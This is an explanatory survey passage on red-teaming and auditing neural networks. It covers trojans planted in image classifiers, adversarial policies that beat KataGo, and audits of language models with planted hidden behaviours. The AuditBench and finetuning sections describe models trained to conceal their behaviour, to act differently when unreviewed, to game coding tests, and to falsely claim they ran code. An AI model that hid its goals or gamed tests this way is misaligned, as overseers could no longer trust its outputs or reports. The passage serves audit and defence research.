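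In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how well such tools work by planting 12 trojans in a ResNet50, four of each of three types. They planted these by continuing the network's training on ImageNet with a few altered or relabelled pictures, which lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures by 2.9 percentage points.

| Type | Example | Altered training pictures per trojan | How often the trigger works |
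|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley pasted onto any picture gives "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | A piggy bank redrawn in the style of jellybeans gives "ruler" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A fork anywhere in a photograph gives "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

They compared nine tools that synthesise or select pictures to explain a chosen wrong answer.

| Tool | What it produces | How well people did |
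|---|---|---|
| TABOR | A patch, with penalties that favour small, simple triggers | Among the worst |
| Feature visualisation, Fourier version (two tools) | Pictures built from waves that strongly activate an output or inner neuron | Among the worst |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN version, inner neurons | Pictures drawn by a small network to activate inner neurons | In between |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN version, output neuron | The same for the neuron of the wrong category | Among the best |
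| Adversarial patch | A patch made by adjusting pixels | In between |
| Feature-level adversaries (two tools) | Patches made by adjusting a generator's activations or retraining the generator | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Natural pictures that affect the network much as feature-level patches do | Among the best |

The test involved 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the output of one tool, and the tenth saw the output of all nine. For each trojan, people looked at ten pictures per tool and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

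With the best method, people chose the right answer 49% of the time. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise a trigger, they recognised about 42% of the triggers. The group that saw all nine tools did best overall, but its lead over the best single tool could be due to chance.

The benchmark also included 16 attribution tools, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the network's answer. Casper and colleagues gave these tools pictures that already contained a planted patch. Most still did little or no better than a simple edge detector at marking where the patch was.

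In some ways, these tests were easier than real debugging. The researchers gave each tool the wrong answer to look for, and gave people a list that included the trigger. Networks also tend to learn trojans unusually strongly. But a developer who knows the model may interpret the pictures better than a member of the public.

### The compute and the reading

Casper and colleagues don't report compute for each tool, but they describe SNAFUE in enough detail for an estimate. It first trains ten synthetic patches, using 64 batches of 32 pictures for each, which takes about 41,000 forward and backward passes through the classifier. It then finds the 300 natural pictures that produce the most similar activations, tests them on 50 photographs, and keeps the best ten. Testing takes another 15,000 forward passes.

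The total of 56,000 passes excludes the generator's work and a single run of the classifier over 265,457 natural pictures, whose results every later search can reuse. AutoAttack takes up to 8,800 passes on a picture that resists it, so one SNAFUE search takes about as many passes as running AutoAttack on six such pictures.

A developer who doesn't know which category is affected would have to repeat the search for all 1,000. That would take 56 million passes, slightly fewer than AutoAttack needed to test 10,000 pictures on the most robust CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier. Someone would also have to look at 10,000 pictures and decide what each group of ten has in common, so human attention may be scarcer than compute for this kind of diagnosis.

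The same tool can find faults that nobody planted. In a search over 5,000 pairs of categories that a network tends to confuse, about 19% of the pairs had a natural picture that made the network mistake one category for the other in at least half of the photographs. Pictures of young children, for example, made the network mistake tandem bicycles for tricycles. A developer could respond by adding training pictures of children with other kinds of bicycle.

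### Finding a trigger without an attack

In a later competition, entrants tried to beat the 49% record and to identify four more trojans whose triggers the organisers kept secret. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that a modified version of the generator attack set a new record on the original 12 and identified all four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). Two other entries identified three of them, and the entry that used SNAFUE identified one.

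TextCAVs also identified all four, without making any adversarial inputs. It starts with a list of words and uses CLIP to represent each one as a vector. A simple learned formula converts this into a vector v in the classifier's own activations. Then:

sensitivity to the word = v · g

where g is the gradient of the wrong category's score with respect to the activations. If the sensitivity is high, moving the activations towards "carrot" raises the score for, say, "drum". TextCAVs repeats this on an ordinary ImageNet network and looks for words to which only the trojaned network is sensitive.

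This takes very little compute and returns words that anyone can read. But it can only find a fault that some word on the list describes, and it needs a similar network without the fault. A developer who suspects that a recent round of training caused a problem may have such a network. If the fault comes from data that both networks learned from, the comparison could miss it.

Style trojans remained difficult for every tool in the benchmark and the competition, although their triggers work on 82% to 100% of pictures, compared with 18% to 40% for the secret triggers. A fault that causes failures more often can therefore be harder to diagnose if people can't recognise or name its trigger.

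### A costly attack that people could learn

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo plays far better than any human. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and each step of the search is called a visit.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat the Go AI KataGo. This attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights.

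The first attacker took 20.4 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained another attacker.

The second attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train, or about six years on one GPU. That is 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

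Yet this attacker loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before it loses the ring.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned this strategy by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, the expert won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent.

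The strategy also worked better against other programs when people used it. The attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because it still planned as if it were playing KataGo. People using the ring strategy have beaten both programs and two other leading ones. A person who understands why a strategy works can adapt it to a new opponent, so the explanation was more useful here than the attacker that led to it.

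### Repairing KataGo

Because people understood the strategy, KataGo's developer could hand-write positions with rings and include them in training. This stopped the original attacker, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other approaches. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program that uses a transformer instead of a convolutional network. The table shows how well the ring strategy worked against each program after new attackers had trained against it.

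| Program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with more ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The rise from 47% to 65% doesn't show that KataGo became weaker, because the attackers had different amounts of training. The repairs did make attacks harder. The final attacker from the nine rounds took 26% as much compute as the program it faced. A fresh attacker took less than 5% as much and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

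Over the nine rounds, the search for attacks also took 18 times as much compute as the retraining. The new attackers mostly used rings with different shapes or different stones inside them. Human players find all of these about equally easy to handle, but KataGo seems to have learned to handle only the kinds of ring that appeared in its training. One attacker trained against the December 2023 version found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no good reason.

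People can recognise and exploit the ring strategy without knowing why KataGo loses to it. KataGo's developer suggested that convolutional networks assess whether a group of stones is safe from small areas of the board, and that this fails for large rings. The transformer program also lost to the strategy, which is strong evidence against this explanation. Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play a likelier cause, because a program that only plays against itself may never meet an opponent who exploits rings, but they haven't tested this. Testing the developer's explanation took 563 GPU-days to train the transformer program, about a quarter of the compute used to find the strategy.

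### Hidden behaviours in language models

Researchers also plant faults in language models and test whether automated auditors can identify them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The models learned these behaviours from either example conversations or invented documents describing the behaviours. They were then trained not to confess when asked.

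The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target model and, in most set-ups, use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if a judge model accepted any of them. The auditor repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
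|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, a program that probes for bad behaviour | 30.9% |
| A batch of replies whose openings another model wrote | 51.6% |
| A batch of user messages written by the target model | 53.2% |
| A batch of texts continued by the target model outside the chat format | 58.0% |

Each of the last three tools uses another model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. The variety seems to matter, because when the auditor had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, its success rate was about 35%. The auditor often failed to use those tools at all.

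Sheshadri and colleagues give the length of an audit but not how much compute it takes, and their figure of 25,000 tokens excludes the tools' output. Generating a batch of 100 replies, each up to 128 tokens long, takes about 1.8 × 10^15 FLOPs on a model with 70 billion parameters. By the formula given earlier, one GCG step with 128 candidates takes about the same amount on a model of that size.

User messages written by the target model helped the auditor identify the bias towards Anthropic's researchers. Some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, so the auditor compared how the model treated people from different companies. It identified the bias in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another, but rarely did so with chat alone.

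The auditor also failed to make use of other clues. One model had learned to write code that passes known tests without solving the problem. A tool that lists the concepts active inside a model listed the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked generic questions about coding and puzzles. Another model grows increasingly cheerful during a conversation. The summaries described this pattern plainly, but the auditor mistook it for flattery.

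Success also depended on how the behaviour had been planted. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned it from conversations and had been trained more effectively not to confess. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that has developed a fault by itself.

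*AuditBench* also describes a 2025 study in which three of four teams of human auditors identified a planted objective. People are hard to use for repeated comparisons because they can't audit the same model again once they know the answer.

Another set of audits suggests that a planted fault can be easier to find when planting it damages the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes 163 models with planted biases and a tool that translates their activations into words. Among models with a gender bias, those that had kept more of their ordinary chat quality tended to reveal less about the bias (a correlation of −0.40). Success rates on damaged models may therefore overstate how often faults would be found in a well-functioning model.

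### Testing a guess instead of looking for one

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied a case where prompts gave no useful clue. They planted five behaviours, such as failing to mention obvious dangers, in versions of Qwen3-8B. The models showed the behaviour only when told that nobody would review their replies. Ten prompt attacks, with 100 replies from each model, produced the behaviour about as often in these models as in control models where it had not been planted.

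Their method trains a model on open examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small random share of its trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need less change to show it everywhere. They measure this as:

recovery = behaviour after limited training / behaviour after full training

After 100 steps with 5% of the parameters, all five models showed their planted behaviour more than their controls did. The share of parameters matters because neither a model nor its control learns anything with too few, and both learn the behaviour with too many.

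The method also agreed with a much larger, earlier search over prompts on faults that nobody had planted. That search found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't, but found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, recovery was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours. This is encouraging, but three behaviours are too few to show how reliable the method is.

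One test is short, but a careful comparison needs many. In an experiment on seven of the *AuditBench* models, Kane and colleagues tried seven fractions of the parameters with five random seeds, on both the suspect model and its control, for a total of 70 training runs per behaviour. The tester also has to suspect the right kind of behaviour first, although examples of a related behaviour were enough in that experiment. The tester can't tell from the result what triggers the behaviour. The researchers also haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

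### Strength and readability

The early image experiments can't show whether strength or readability matters more, because the patches made with a generator were both stronger and more readable. The other evidence favours readability. TextCAVs identified four triggers without attacking the network, while nobody could reliably identify the style triggers, even though they work almost every time. In *AuditBench*, the best tools used little compute per prompt and returned ordinary text.

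The strength of the search still matters, because a weak one may find nothing for people to study. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring strategy in the roughly three years that Go players had been using KataGo. They also tried several simple hand-coded strategies, and none worked well against the version with the passing rule. Finding the failure took a long search, and people could learn from it because the attacker had to win with legal moves that Go players know how to read. A GCG attack with the same compute would still return a string from which people could learn very little.

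A strong and readable attack can also suggest the wrong explanation. In the 2023 study, Casper and colleagues looked for natural objects that would make a network mistake clothing for vehicles or traffic signs, a possible danger for self-driving cars. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs. Only one of the 1,000 natural pictures that the network treated as most similar to those patches worked on more than half. The patches must have relied on something that most of the natural pictures lacked. Checking one natural picture on 50 photographs takes 50 forward passes, so a developer can easily test an explanation before trying to repair the model.
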